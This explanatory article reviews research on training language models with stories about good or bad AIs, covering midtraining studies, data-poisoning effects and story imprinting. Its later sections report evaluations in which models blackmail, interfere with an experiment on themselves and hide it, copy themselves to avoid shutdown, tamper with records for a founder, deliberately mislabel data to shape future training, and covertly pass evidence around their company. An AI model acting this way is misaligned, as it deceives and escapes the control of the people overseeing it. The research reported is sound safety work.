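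OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the documents from Tice's team on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. It compares three versions of the model. After pretraining, one was trained on 340 million tokens about good AIs, another on as many about bad AIs, and the third on neither. The researchers then trained all three on math and coding problems with reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

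On the multiple-choice questions that Tice's team wrote, the three versions ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model that had read about bad AIs generally did about as well as the one that had read about good AIs, and better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example in coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

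The blackmail test was an exception, since the model trained on documents about good AIs did better there than the one trained on documents about bad AIs. But neither did worse than the version trained on no extra documents. If text about evil AIs caused blackmail, adding 340 million tokens of it should have worsened the result. Blackmail was also the only behaviour in the conversation tests that did not improve during reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, so training for skills could still contribute to it.

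OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which helped it learn good conduct later. That would also explain why the bad-AI model that Tice's team trained did better than expected after post-training. This alternative explanation is important because it implies that a model needs to know about HAL to avoid behaving like him. However, the model had already been trained on most of what people have written about AI, and the extra documents were a small addition, so the experiment cannot show what effect the original training data had.

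### How easily later training overrides the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues avoided the influence of existing stories by inventing a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which among other rules favours crews that have had less work that year, or it can hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

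They repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter, and its answers favored rules over profit about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

The result suggests that good stories may not protect a model through later training. It also helps to explain the blackmail. If a few examples can cancel the effect of millions of tokens of text, ordinary safety training should cancel most of what a model has learned from stories about evil AIs, at least in situations that the training covers. The stories would matter mainly where the training left a gap, as Kutasov and colleagues proposed.

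To study such a gap, Baines and colleagues also trained the model on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested it on the other two, which it had only read about. It followed these two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. In a smaller model the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Most of these results come from a single training run in one artificial setting, and they concern rules for hiring crews, which are very different from blackmail.

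Other teams have had more success by combining documents with conversations. Researchers at Anthropic had a model read explanations of how it should behave before they trained it on examples. This reduced misbehaviour more than the examples alone, with either 1,250 or 80,000 examples. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) describes a similar method, tested on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that training on conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in unfamiliar situations. The evidence so far suggests that documents about good AIs can supplement training on good examples but cannot replace it.

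There is also a dispute about whether the method could do harm. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that language models are good at telling where a text came from, so an advanced model may recognise the stories as fabrications by its own developers. It might then become a suspicious character that distrusts them. A reply defending the method proposes telling the model openly that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. It also cites a 2025 finding that the reliability of a document's supposed source had little or no effect on how well such training worked. The danger is speculative, being open takes little effort, and Anthropic's stories were already plainly fictional.

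### Characters who resemble the assistant

The hypothesis emphasizes stories about machines, but stories about people can also change an assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none containing AIs, in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes rude, and the helper responds by slipping harmful advice into a friendly answer.

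The researchers then had another model play a user discussing everyday problems with GPT-4.1. When the user turned rude partway through, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, such as recommending that the user bypass a kitchen circuit breaker. It gave none when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations, so the hundred stories, 1.7% of the total, must account for nearly all of the difference.

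In another experiment, a different model, Kimi K2.6, picked up a preference that no character had expressed in words. The helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator described body language suggesting that they disliked the work. After the training, Kimi K2.6 was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

Assistants copied some characters more than others. The researchers wrote helpful characters who talked about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters who talked about crows instead. After reading about both, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees. It also learned more from characters with ties to famous universities than from otherwise identical characters with ties to less famous ones. The researchers call this the affinity effect. When they instructed the model to be unhelpful, it learned more from the unhelpful characters, so the effect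 depends on how closely a character resembles the role the model is playing. Television viewers also seem to be more easily influenced by drama characters they resemble, although a model's resemblance to a character involves no sympathy or shared distress.

These were very short stories written for the purpose, and the models read them after being trained as assistants. Nobody knows how strong the effect is when a story is one among billions of documents in pretraining. If it does carry over, the Terminator may be a less harmful influence than his fame suggests, because he resembles an assistant only in being a machine. HAL 9000 is more worrying because he is polite, competent and helpful until the crew plan to disconnect him, much as the helpers in these stories are until someone insults them.

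### The failures that remain

According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero, the best possible score, on tests of this kind. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and its sister model Sonnet 4.5 are less impressive because Anthropic had trained both on situations similar to the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

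A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7%. Claude Opus 4's rate was 96%, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

Lynch and colleagues also searched for new kinds of failure in models from six companies. In one invented scenario, a research team plans to remove part of a model's ability to describe its own inner states, over the objections of the team's AI assistant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In another scenario, a company founder asks an AI to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20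 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. The researchers had searched for situations that would make particular models fail, so these rates are not typical and can't be used to rank the models fairly.

Some of the failures resemble the old stories. When the researchers simulated an agent whose operator was shutting it down, Gemini first copied itself to avoid deletion and later hid another copy. But the AI that helped the founder was too obedient, which is not how evil machines usually behave in films.

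Other models misbehaved for reasons a reader might admire. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to judge whether another AI had followed an instruction. The other AI had refused, on moral grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was that it had not complied. When the researchers said this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When they said the wrong label would be used for that training instead, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time. In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had misreported a safety result. It could not contact outsiders itself, so it gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee and helped her word a question about it, which she posted in a private channel shared with safety researchers at other organisations.

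These models resemble the hero of a story about a good AI more than the villain of a story about an evil one. A hero who defies an unjust order makes a better plot than one who declines politely and reports the problem, and a model could learn from such heroes that a good cause excuses deceiving the people it works for. Nobody has tested whether stories about admirable AIs encourage such deception. A simple test would compare a model trained on stories in which the AI acts secretly for a good cause with one trained on stories in which it objects openly and then stops.
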